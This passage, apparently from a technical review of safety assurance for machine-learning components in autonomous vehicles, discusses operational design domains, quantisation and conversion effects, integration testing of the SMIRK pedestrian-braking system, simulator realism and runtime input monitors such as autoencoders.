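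Developers can still specify conditions for the whole system, such as position, speed and weather. The dispute is about what those conditions imply for the model's inputs. A driver can use "clear daylight" to decide when to use the function, but the phrase does not define a set of images. Some of the work that Dario and colleagues review therefore checks only vehicle and environment variables, while other work defines the ODD through properties of the data. Cappi and colleagues connect the two approaches by using camera geometry to calculate the runway's position and shape in the image from the aircraft's position. They then check whether a set of landing images represents the specified conditions.

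Geometric conditions translate well into image properties. A pedestrian's distance and the camera's focal length determine roughly how many pixels tall the person will be. But no comparable formula turns "rural road" or "light rain" into pixel values, so developers have to rely on examples for those conditions.

Dario and colleagues also separate three ideas that people often merge. The ODD covers the operating conditions the developers intend. *In-distribution* inputs resemble the training data. The *model scope* contains the inputs on which the model is accurate enough. A pedestrian carrying a large mirror may be within the ODD but unlike anything in the training data. The model can also produce a wrong output for an ordinary image that closely resembles the training data.

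Defining an operational design domain (ODD) is possible and useful, but an ODD only limits where the system operates. It does not guarantee that the model works there. A safety case needs separate evidence that the verification data cover the ODD and that the model performs well throughout it. Every gap in that coverage is a deployment assumption and should go in the log.

### Deriving operating conditions from data

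Experts usually write the ODD early in development. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the other direction and calculate it from recorded operation. They treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as speed and altitude. Any new condition gets a score from each point, which is 1 at the point itself and falls along a bell curve with distance. The method combines the scores α₁, α₂ and so on into an overall affinity:

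α = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × …

If two recorded points give a new condition scores of 0.5 and 0.6, its affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The condition counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if its affinity reaches a threshold. Points with close neighbours get wider curves than isolated ones, so a single unusual recording adds little to the ODD. If developers know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby curves until the affinity of those conditions falls below a set limit. The method sets the threshold using recordings kept out of the calculation, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions.

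Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system with a known ODD. They used 622,110 recorded points for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then checked a million further points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. However, at a threshold meant to exclude 10% of valid conditions, it included only 59% of the vertical ODD's points and 46% of the horizontal ODD's. These percentages are low because the 10% applies to conditions distributed like the recordings, which did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

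A simpler approach is to draw the smallest convex shape around the recorded points, but that shape also encloses gaps in the data. In a test with one region excluded, this approach wrongly accepted 55% of the points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after the researchers marked the region as outside.

The method's main weakness is that it finds conditions that are common in the recordings, and these conditions may not be safe. If a fleet often drives too fast in fog, fast driving in fog will fall inside the calculated ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. The method's settings can also greatly affect the result when data are sparse. In an artificial test with five measurements and a fixed threshold, the default setting produced a region that overlapped the true one by at most 0.029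 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another setting reached 0.591.

The method does not settle the dispute about images, because it works on a few measurements rather than on pixels. For the pedestrian detector, it could show that the training drives included no low sun only if someone had recorded the sun's height, and that every pedestrian was upright only if someone had recorded posture.

### From the development model to the installed one

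Platform validation in the 2025 version covers every difference between the log and the finished platform. For example, if the platform has a newer release of a library, developers need evidence that the new release is compatible with the old one. In the 2021 version, developers check the hardware during integration and may need a different model if the hardware is unsuitable.

In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the computer matches the one recorded in the log, but moving from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite changes the model in two ways. *Conversion* translates the model into TensorFlow Lite's format, and *quantisation* stores its numbers with fewer bits.

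Suppose a network's weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27. An 8-bit integer can hold the whole numbers from −127 to 127, so a step of 0.01 covers the range. A weight of 0.734 becomes 73, which stands for 0.73, an error of 0.004. No rounding error can exceed half a step, or 0.005. But if one weight is 12.7 and all the weights share the same step, the step has to be 0.1. The error can then reach 0.05, and weights closer to zero than that become zero.

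Quantisation often rounds the network's intermediate results too. Their range depends on the input, so developers run sample images through the network to choose the scale, a step called *calibration*. If the samples were all taken on dull days, values from a sunny day may exceed the chosen range and get cut off. The choice of calibration images is therefore another assumption to log.

Rounding can disable a detector entirely. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) traces one such failure to storing box coordinates and confidence scores in the same block of output. If coordinates run up to 640 pixels and scores only up to 1, an 8-bit step of about 2.5 rounds every score to zero, so the network returns no detections. Neither better calibration nor finer scales for the weights will help. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes an 8-bit detector with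 the same symptom: all 8,400 output positions had nonzero coordinates and zero scores. The researchers did not establish the cause.

### Why equal accuracy is not equivalence

The installed model can make different mistakes from the original at the same overall rate, which is harder to notice than a total failure. If each model is right on 950 of 1,000 images, they may fail on the same 50 images or on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 100 images, or 10%.

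The pattern of errors matters because the original errors may involve distant pedestrians, while the new ones involve people directly in front of the car. Any list of predicted errors, such as the 2021 erroneous behaviour log, would then describe the wrong model. Small changes can also affect detections near a threshold. With SMIRK's threshold of 0.448, a fall in confidence from 0.450 to 0.446 would remove a detection.

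Shin measured this kind of disagreement by running the same image classifier on several chips. At full 32-bit precision, the chips' results matched on all 1,000 test images. In an 8-bit version with identical scales, the results matched on all 1,000 only if the chips used the same software routine for integer arithmetic. Otherwise, the results differed on 35 to 42 images. In one comparison, a graphics processor and an ordinary processor gave different results on 39 images, although their accuracies were close, at 76.2% and 75.0%.

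These results affect cars that run the same model on two different computers and compare the outputs to detect faults. Both computers could be working correctly and still disagree on about 4% of inputs. Shin also tried restricting the scales to powers of two. In other research, this had produced identical results on a single graphics processor, but between two different chips it increased the disagreements from 42 to as many as 131. Shin tested one unit of each device on image classification, so the 4% is not an estimate for pedestrian detection. It is still a good reason to run the final test on the target chip and compare results image by image.

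### Measured differences in deployed models

The loss from quantisation varies widely between detectors. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) covers detectors for pedestrians and other exposed road users, and *Moving Like a Human* (2026) covers a person detector for a very low-power chip. Shin also tested DETR, a general object detector. In the results below, precision is the share of detections that are correct, while average precision also reflects missed objects.

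| Detector and source | Measure | Before 8-bit quantisation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large road-user detector, *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* | Precision | 0.718 | 0.546 |
| DETR, Shin | Mean average precision | 0.421 | 0.240 |
| Person detector with minimum–maximum calibration, *Moving Like a Human* | Average precision | 0.702 | 0.694 |
| The same person detector with the library's default calibration, *Moving Like a Human* | Average precision | 0.702 | 0.361 |

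The person detector used the same weights in both tests, so calibration alone caused the difference in results. The detector lost almost nothing when calibrated with the smallest and largest values observed, but lost half its score with the library's default, a moving average. Shin found the opposite in DETR, which lost 37% of its score after a toolchain with minimum–maximum calibration quantised part of the network. It lost nothing with a toolchain that averaged the values. Shin's toolchains also differed in other ways, so calibration may not explain the whole gap. Still, a team can't assume that a setting that worked for one detector will suit another.

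Quantisation can also change which model is best. A smaller road-user detector, trained to imitate the large one, had a precision of 0.748 after quantisation, higher than even the large model's score before quantisation. Developers who choose a model in stage four using only results from before quantisation may therefore pick one that performs badly on the car's computer.

Storing numbers in 16 bits is usually safer than storing them in 8. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a child detector for which 16-bit storage reduced accuracy by 0.2–0.4%, compared with 3–5% for 8-bit floating point. The developers used the 16-bit version in their field trial.

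Tests on clean images do not show whether the installed model still tolerates poor ones. *CrowdCC* (2026) reports 104 comparisons of how image corruption affects models that count people in crowds. Moving from 32 to 16 bits changed the performance loss from corruption by a median of 0.04 percentage points, while moving to 8 bits changed it by 1.91. The 8-bit versions tolerated corruption better in 60 comparisons and worse in 44, so developers cannot correct for the change with a fixed allowance. In Paterson and colleagues' example, a verification test measures how much fog it takes before the stop-sign detector no longer meets its requirement. That limit applies to the model before conversion, so developers need to measure it again afterwards.

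Conversion can cause errors even without quantisation. *A Differential Testing Framework to Evaluate Image Recognition Model Robustness* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) found that moving a model between libraries changed up to 100% of its labels. Changing the hardware did not alter labels in these tests, which fits Shin's finding for full-precision models. In their work on the repair tool FetaFix, Louloudakis and colleagues converted three image-recognition models between four libraries. Of 36 conversions, 11 failed to run, 15 changed some labels and 10 had no detected problem. FetaFix corrected 462 of the 755 faults it detected (61%). Developers can find such faults relatively easily by comparing the original and converted models on the same images.

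Developers also need to check what the device is running. In Shin's tests, one Qualcomm chip did not apply the scales supplied with a quantised model, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, even though the model compiled and ran without an error message. A different manufacturer's compiler rejected the same kind of file, which is inconvenient but safer. A milder problem occurred in the child-detection project, where the team requested 4-bit numbers and received 16-bit ones without warning. A validation report should therefore record the precision and software in use on the device, as well as the settings requested.

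### Time as a safety property

A detection can be correct but come too late. At 20 metres per second, a car travels another 2 metres before it can respond for every extra 100 milliseconds of delay. The camera adds to the processing delay. If it takes ten images a second, a pedestrian who appears just after one image is not captured until the next, up to 100 milliseconds later. Hawkins and colleagues warn that fetching sensor data over an external network can also add an unacceptable delay.

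Average speed is weak evidence that results will always arrive in time. The relevant measure is the *worst-case execution time*, the longest that processing can take under any permitted conditions. In the 2021 guidance, this time must stay within the limit in every scenario for a vehicle control loop that contains an ML component. Processing may take longer when a crowded street produces more candidate boxes to sort, other software uses the same processor, or a hot computer slows itself down. The true worst case may be longer than any time seen in testing, so developers need a margin and a rule for late results.

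Compression does not always save time either. In Shin's tests, an 8-bit classifier ran 2.1 times faster than the 32-bit version on one processor and 1.8 times slower on another. On a small processor without suitable integer instructions, the time per image rose from 680 to 1,123 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second would travel almost 9 metres in the extra time. The 8-bit versions in *CrowdCC* were slower in 17 of 104 measurements, partly because converting data between formats took time. Louloudakis and colleagues found that compiler settings intended to speed up a model could slow it down by as much as 81%.

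An accelerator chip may handle only part of the network. When Shin ran DETR on one, the compiler left most of the network on the main processor. Each image took 41 milliseconds on the accelerator and 911 on the main processor, or about a second in total. Testing the accelerator alone would have missed most of the delay. Most of Shin's timings are medians from single runs, so they show where delays arise but do not establish a worst case.

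Developers can connect timing to the safety requirement by counting every late result as a missed pedestrian. For SMIRK with its safety cage, late results for another 4% of pedestrians would raise the miss rate from 3.2% to 7.2%, above the 7% limit, even with no additional recognition errors.

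## Testing the model inside the system

Rerunning the verification images on the car's computer shows whether the installed model still finds pedestrians, and how quickly. To learn whether the car then brakes for them, engineers need *integration testing*, which means running the model as part of the system and checking what the system does.

In model verification, testers check the model's outputs on fixed images against an ML safety requirement. In integration testing under the 2021 guidance, they check the whole system's behaviour in operational scenarios against a system safety requirement. For SMIRK, that requirement is to start braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

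Each steering or braking command also changes what the moving car's camera records next, which creates a *closed loop* that a fixed set of images cannot reproduce.

In the 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues limit integration tests to the platform's effect on the model, but they require a written test plan, which the 2021 version does not. The plan lists the tests, the expected outcomes and the reasons for thinking the tests sufficient. Writing down the expected outcomes before testing makes it harder to adjust the pass mark to suit the results.

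The rest of the testing in this stage depends on the scenarios. Under the 2021 guidance, the set of scenarios should represent real events during the system's life and be relevant to its safety requirements. For a self-driving car, the set might include changing lanes on a motorway and crossing a roundabout. For a system that diagnoses retinal disease, a scenario can follow a clinical pathway, the series of steps a patient goes through.

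### Forms of integration test

Testers can combine real and simulated parts in several ways.

| Form | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Faults in how the software parts work together, including in rare or dangerous events | Sensor noise, road friction, delays in the real hardware |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some equipment, such as the control computer | Late results, overload, faulty connections | Anything wrong with the parts still simulated |
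| Vehicle in the loop | A whole car, driving in virtual surroundings | Real steering and braking | Errors that only real sensor data cause |
| Mixed reality | The car, its sensors and most of the scene, with virtual objects added | Errors caused by real sensor noise, without putting anyone in front of the car | How the sensors would respond to a real object in the same place |
| Shadow deployment | Everything, but the new system controls nothing | Unexpected inputs, disagreements with the system in control | The effects of the new system's own actions |
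| Controlled trial | Everything, on a test track or under supervision | How the complete system behaves with its users | Rare events, behaviour without the supervision |

The 2021 guidance recommends testing on the target system or with hardware in the loop, and allows simulation where these are impractical. It warns that friction changes as parts wear, and that simulators often poorly model sensor noise, such as the reflections that confuse a laser scanner.

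Shadow deployment would produce very little evidence about an emergency brake, even though it tests the system in real traffic without putting anyone at risk. Suppose a driver notices a pedestrian and slows down with six seconds to spare. The time to collision never falls below four seconds, so SMIRK's detector never receives an image. Only encounters that drivers handle badly would test the system, and it could not intervene in those because a shadow deployment has no control of the brakes.

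The names in the table are not standardised. For example, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses "hardware in the loop" for a drive with a complete physical car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each test by six components: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the positioning, the steering and brakes, and the control computer. A safety case should state whether each component was real, recorded or simulated. Recordings need their own category because a replayed image is real but does not respond to the car.

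### SMIRK's 38 scenarios

SMIRK is unusually useful to examine because its developers published the whole safety case, including unfavourable test results. Borg and colleagues described each drive towards a pedestrian by six properties: the car's speed (three options) and the pedestrian's starting position (three), distance (three), appearance (six), speed (three) and crossing angle (five). That makes 2,430 combinations. Drives towards other objects had five properties and 324 combinations.

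To reduce these numbers, the team used *pairwise testing*, which aims to include every pair of values in at least one test. Three properties with two values each, for example, have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests contain every pair. A software tool reduced the 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios and the 324 to 13. The team then set the distances and speeds so that the car would hit the pedestrian or object unless it braked.

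They also repeated all 38 scenarios after randomly changing every number in them by up to 10%. These changes could turn a collision into a near miss, where braking would no longer be the right response. The simulator can check whether a collision would happen without braking, so nobody had to work out the correct response by hand.

SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for no other object in both the original scenarios and the varied runs. Processing an image took at most 51.6 milliseconds, about half the limit.

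The detailed results are less reassuring than the verdicts. The car collided with the pedestrian in two of the 25 pedestrian drives and came within 1, 3 and 4 metres in three others. Borg and colleagues give no collision count for the varied runs, which SMIRK could pass just by starting to brake.

Most of the drives were also slow. SMIRK is meant for roads with speeds up to 70 km/h, or about 19 metres per second, but the median starting speed in the pedestrian drives was 6 metres per second. Only five drives started at 15 metres per second or more. One of those ended in a collision and another was the 1-metre miss. In about half of the 25 drives, the recorded starting speed is outside the range planned for that scenario, and the paper does not explain why.

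The drives do not test the whole requirement. SMIRK must brake *only* if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so it must not brake for someone waiting safely at the roadside. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, the person is on a collision course. The other 13 scenarios show that SMIRK does not brake for spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, but they do not test whether it brakes for a pedestrian who is in no danger. SMIRK uses the radar and the collision calculation, not the neural network, to determine whether a collision is imminent, so no test of the model could have covered this.

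### False detections that justify braking

Some model errors also matter less in integration testing. A badly fitting box around a real pedestrian counts as a false detection, but it would still justify braking. SMIRK's model made 990 false detections on the whole verification set, and 512 of them involved children, nearly all more than 80 metres away. A child at that distance occupies only a few pixels, so a small error in the box is enough to fail the overlap test.

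Borg and colleagues use "false positive" only for the model's errors and "ghost braking" for when the car brakes wrongly. With the safety cage, 533 false detections remained, all involving a real pedestrian.

A false-positive count can greatly overstate the risk of ghost braking. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed share of the errors, because the share that is harmless depends on what is in the images. They have to look at the errors or run the system.

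### What went into the erroneous behaviour log

SMIRK's log, which the 2021 guidance requires, has three main entries. The model performs worse on pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. The component also missed 24% of children beyond 80 metres, although that distance is outside its operating conditions. The part of the safety cage that detects unfamiliar inputs is unreliable at close range, so the developers switched it off for objects nearer than 10 metres.

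Borg and colleagues found all three problems by analysing images. The two collisions are not in the log, which is consistent with the guidance because the model made no errors in those drives. However, this leaves the most serious test results out of the only record that the stage provides for failures. A team should record them in the hazard analysis for the whole system, where someone can decide whether the car needs to start braking earlier.

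Testers should also use the log to design scenarios. For example, the detector misses many people at the edge of the picture, so testers could add drives in which someone steps into view close to the car. None of the six properties that define SMIRK's scenarios controls whether the edge of the picture cuts off the pedestrian.

### Whether the scenarios suffice

The 2021 argument needs a justification, J6.1, that the chosen scenarios are enough. To judge whether a list of 38 passes could provide one, we can calculate what they could prove under ideal conditions.

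Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of encounters, and each test is an independent random draw from those encounters. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 38 tests without a failure, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 7.6%, so the system could still fail in about one encounter in 13.

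Even that figure is too favourable, because it pools two kinds of failure. Taken separately, the 25 pedestrian drives give an upper bound of 11% on the rate of failing to brake, and the 13 object drives give one of 21% for ghost braking. Adding the 38 varied runs would reduce the pooled bound to 3.9%, but their numbers differ from the originals by only a few per cent, so they add much less evidence than independent tests would. If success means avoiding the pedestrian, SMIRK failed in two of the 25 pedestrian drives, and the upper bound on its failure rate is 23%.

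Demonstrating a low failure rate takes far more tests. About 3,000 drives without a failure would support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to human drivers'.

None of these bounds applies to SMIRK in use, because its developers chose the scenarios for variety rather than sampling them at random. A set with many difficult encounters would overstate the failure rate on the road, and one with many slow drives would understate it. The calculation shows only that 38 passes would establish little even with perfect sampling.

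If every pair of values occurs in at least one test, the tests will expose any failure that a particular pair always causes. For example, a detector that never recognises running children would fail at least once. Pairwise tests can miss a failure that happens only some of the time or one that needs three conditions together. There are 90 combinations of appearance, walking speed and crossing angle, and 25 drives can include at most 25 of them.

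SMIRK's published scenarios do not quite support even the claim of pairwise coverage. Six appearances and five crossing angles make 30 pairs, and each drive contains only one, so 25 drives cannot cover them all. In the published list, just one pedestrian moves straight towards the car, in a drive that ended in a collision, so the other five appearances never occur with that angle. Two planned values are missing from the object scenarios. Every object moves in from the side, and none stands still in the lane. Some pairs are physically impossible, since a motionless object at the roadside can't be on a collision course, but motionless cones in the lane are common.

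A good justification for J6.1 would therefore explain separately why these properties matter, why the selected values represent each property, and why pairs are enough. It should also include a check that the final list contains the claimed pairs. SMIRK's properties don't cover groups of people or pedestrians who emerge from behind a parked vehicle. Its developers deliberately restricted it to one object at a time, which is legitimate if the claim includes that restriction.

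Testers can also use results to choose the next tests. Other researchers do this with search algorithms that repeatedly adjust a scenario to bring the system closer to failure. Borg and colleagues think testing should start with a systematic grid, and they regard search as a useful addition. For SMIRK, an obvious place to search is around the two collisions, to find the distance and speed at which braking no longer prevents an impact. That boundary would be more useful to an assessor than another hundred passed tests at low speed.

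### Whether the simulator is representative

In the SMIRK safety case, the claim that the simulation represents the operational system (G6.5) is almost true by definition, since SMIRK operates only in that simulator. A carmaker that wanted to use the results for a real vehicle would have to support the claim from scratch.

A simulator creates *false confidence* when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and *false alarms* when the reverse happens. Safety engineers worry more about false confidence, but false alarms can lead developers to change a sound system to suit a flaw in the simulator.

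In an early system-level comparison, Stocco and colleagues built a one-sixteenth-scale model car and a digital copy of it, and let three neural networks steer each around the same 11-metre track. They disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths. Each network drove both cars for one lap with each effect at each strength, 570 laps in total. The researchers scored a failed lap by how early the car left the track and whether it recovered.

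The simulated and physical cars' scores matched in 58% of conditions. The physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. A safety case depends most on how the physical car performs in conditions that the cars passed in simulation. The physical car failed in 25 of 86 such conditions (29%). Simulation was particularly misleading for one network when brightness and contrast changed. The network completed seven of 15 such laps in simulation but only one on the real track.

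Digital attacks on the images produced the opposite pattern. In 16 of 36 further comparisons, they did less harm to the physical car than to the simulated one, and they never did more. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens such attacks. A simulator may therefore underestimate the harm from one hazard and overestimate it from another, so no single safety margin can correct both errors.

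The study probably overstates how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator. The researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so the two cars did not run identical models. With only one lap per condition, chance may also account for some of the differences. Still, the experiment shows that testing the model alone can miss differences in how the car drives. In ordinary driving, the steering commands in the two settings did not differ significantly, but the cars' positions on the track did.

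Borg and colleagues called for more comparisons of this kind when they published SMIRK. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) made one that avoids the problem of separate models. They ran the same driving systems in four settings, using another small car. One system steered directly from camera images and had learned from real images only. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. All runs succeeded when the obstacles stood on straight sections in the familiar room. The harder tests gave the following failures:

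| System and test | Physical car | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, obstacles in and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles in and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

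The same camera system produced a complete set of false alarms in one test and complete false confidence in another. The false alarms persisted with a real car and simulated images, but disappeared with real images and virtual obstacles. This suggests that the simulated images caused them, rather than the car's motion.

The researchers tested what had caused the depth-sensor system's failures by giving the planner the true obstacle positions. The physical car then completed all eight runs, so its earlier failures came from perception. The simulation had not reproduced them because its sensor data was too clean.

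This result also illustrates a limit of the 3/*n* calculation. When the tests are simulated, the statistical bound applies only to the system in the simulator. Eight clean runs in the simulator would put the failure rate below 31%, yet four of the eight physical runs failed. Eight physical runs are too few to establish the true failure rate.

The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same commands, it travelled 30% farther, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius. Its right turns were much closer to reality, and the researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the simulator used right turns. Its braking distance was 12% too short, which would make a system like SMIRK look better than it is.

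These were small cars driving indoors at low speed, so the percentages do not apply to full-size vehicles. Mixed reality also had the benefit of a motion-capture system that tracked the car's position to within a millimetre. Still, the experiments show that tests on a careful digital copy of a vehicle can produce either false passes or false failures.

### Arguing that a simulator is good enough

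In a 2026 survey of 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a simulator for the particular claim it has to support. Much research on simulators tries to make them more realistic, but realism is easy to mistake for validity. Even if a simulator's images resemble photographs, a car that passes tests in it may fail the same tests on a road. Almost all the studies report some form of measurement or validation, but only 61 use measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

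For SMIRK, that would mean dividing G6.5 into smaller claims about the parts that affect braking. These claims would be that the radar detects people at the right distances, that the simulated camera images produce the same detections as real images, and that the simulated brakes respond as fast and as strongly as real ones. Each claim needs a physical measurement and a tolerance.

The test results can help set the tolerances. In the drive that ended with a gap of 1 metre, the car started at 15 metres per second. At that speed it covers a metre in 67 milliseconds, so a 67-millisecond error in the simulated brake delay could turn the pass into a collision. In a drive with a gap of 30 metres, the same error would hardly matter.

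The radar is probably the hardest part to validate. Borg and colleagues gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object the signature of a simple sphere. They acknowledge that better signatures might have changed the system results, and that it takes a sensor expert to judge them, whereas anyone can see whether the pictures look realistic. Almost nothing in the scenery varies except the clouds, so the tests contain few of the things that might confuse the detector on a real road.

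Running the scenarios in a second simulator is an easy check on the first. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. If the results differ, at least one simulator must be wrong. Matching results are some evidence that both are right, but not proof, because both may leave out the same thing, such as sensor noise.

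Validation also requires physical repeats of some scenarios, on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. Testers need to include some simulated passes, because repeating only the failures cannot reveal scenarios that pass in simulation but fail on the track. Stocco and colleagues tried choosing passes by selecting the conditions in which the network's uncertainty in simulation was above the median. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. This selection would have cut the physical tests from 86 to 42 and still found 21 of the 25 failures. In all four missed failures, the car left the track and did not return. Because these failures were severe, a team that uses this method should also repeat a random sample of the passes with lower uncertainty.

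## Checking inputs while the system runs

Testers cannot try every input a car will meet, so both versions of AMLAS also call for monitors, which observe the ML component during operation and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) had already listed the model's inputs, environment, internal state and outputs as things to monitor. The 2021 version of AMLAS kept all four. Its claim G6.8 is that monitoring will identify any predicted erroneous behaviour that could breach a safety requirement. The 2025 version calls for monitors that match the description of the operating environment, but its argument pattern has no equivalent of G6.8.

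### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues distinguish three ideas and match a type of monitor to each. An *ODD monitor* checks whether the system is in its intended conditions. An *OOD monitor* checks whether an input is unlike the training data. An *error monitor*, which they call an out-of-model-scope monitor, checks whether the model is likely to be wrong. The three monitors often give different results.

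An input can resemble the training data but lie outside the ODD. Of the 12,212 training images in the runway data that Dario and colleagues used, only 7,868 lay inside their ODD. They removed the rest before training, but a model trained on the full set would have learned from 4,344 images taken in conditions where it should not be used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives an example of the reverse, a rare traffic sign that belongs on the intended roads but appears in very few training images.

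Familiar inputs can also produce errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows an unaltered photograph of a frog that a classifier labelled as a ship, and a heavily overexposed photograph of a cat that it labelled correctly. An ideal out-of-distribution monitor would accept the frog photograph, missing the error, and might well reject the cat photograph.

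A model can be right on inputs outside the ODD and wrong on inputs inside it. In the runway tests, the ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images because the aircraft was outside the permitted approach, yet the model was correct on more than three-quarters of those images. SMIRK's detector often misses pedestrians at the edge of the picture, even on permitted roads in permitted light.

Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" more broadly in their review, which covers the whole development process and includes outlier, novelty and anomaly detection. They give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars, which might encounter a Chinese sign that is outside the ODD, a rare sign that the training data barely cover, or a sign that the model failed to learn because of how developers trained it. They count all three as OOD relative to either the ODD or the model. However, a monitor that compares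 images with the training data could easily accept the third sign, because the data may contain plenty of examples of it. A safety case that claims "OOD detection" therefore needs to specify which of these kinds of input the monitor can detect.

### Range and sensor checks

The simplest monitors compare measurements with fixed limits. If each measurement *v*ⱼ has a lower limit *l*ⱼ and an upper limit *u*ⱼ, the system is inside its ODD when

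*l*ⱼ ≤ *v*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ for every *j*

For the runway detector, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees either way and four other angles within their limits. Engineers take such limits from the ODD, so the monitor needs no training, and an assessor can check the rules directly.

The method assumes that the sensors are accurate and measure every condition that matters. The runway ODD requires clear daylight, but the data included no weather measurements, so the monitor could not detect fog. Fixed limits also treat each condition separately, so they can miss unsafe combinations, such as a speed of 60 km/h in heavy rain, where each may be safe on its own.

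Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance address such combinations with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how conditions influence one another, with a probability attached to each influence. As the car drives, the network combines current measurements with the uncertainty in the model and its data. It estimates how likely the detector is to behave correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. A single probability replaces a set of yes-or-no checks, but engineers have to justify the probabilities they put into the network.

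Sensor checks look for signs that measurements are wrong, such as a camera that keeps sending the same image or a reading that jumps by an impossible amount. Some faults produce plausible values. Hodge and colleagues mention software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 is a hot day in Celsius and just below freezing in Fahrenheit, so a range check would accept it either way, but comparing it with a second thermometer would reveal the mistake.

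### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. If the original has *d* pixel values *x*ᵢ and the rebuilt version has values *x̂*ᵢ, the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference:

*e* = (1/*d*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

The monitor raises an alarm if *e* exceeds a threshold *θ*. This assumes that the network rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, which is not always true. A plain grey wall is easy to rebuild even if no training image contained one.

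SMIRK's autoencoder compresses its input into 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original size. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image. Its reconstruction error changed clearly at nightfall or in heavy fog, but hardly at all for a strange object, because most of the pixels belonged to the background. They got better results by cutting out the area that the detector had marked as a pedestrian and stretching it to a pedestrian's average proportions. The whole-image version might still be useful for monitoring the ODD.

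They set the threshold at 0.004, where the number of rejected validation images roughly equalled the number of known outliers. Developers of a real car would not know how many outliers to expect, so they could instead choose a threshold that, say, 1% of ordinary held-out images exceed. That fixes the false-alarm rate on similar images, but it does not establish how many outliers the monitor will catch.

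### Results for SMIRK's autoencoder

SMIRK's developers tested the autoencoder on two sets of images. These are the results for objects within 80 metres:

| Data | False detections, model alone | False detections, with autoencoder | Missed pedestrians, model alone | Missed pedestrians, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

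On the internal test data, the autoencoder removed 431 false detections and 20 correct ones. With the same network and threshold, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones on the verification data, so nine out of ten rejections were wrong. A safety case based only on the internal results would greatly overstate how well the monitor works.

All the additional misses in the verification data were within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 involved the one male figure, 203 the child and 13 the woman. At close range, the man probably resembled the training figures less than the woman and child did, although the published results do not identify the cause. On real roads, the false-alarm rate could also depend on who is crossing, and an average over all pedestrians would hide this.

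The autoencoder rejected every simple shape in both sets, but the developers had used cylinders as examples of outliers during development. The results therefore show that the monitor can separate computer-generated people from a few plain solids, but not how it would handle statues, dogs, cyclists or pictures of people on the side of a bus.

The developers switched the autoencoder off at distances below 10 metres because even the cylinders' reconstruction errors overlapped with those of pedestrians at that range. They attribute the overlap to a shortage of close-up training images. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers that distance in one second, during which only the hand-written rules can reject a false detection.

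### Distance in feature space

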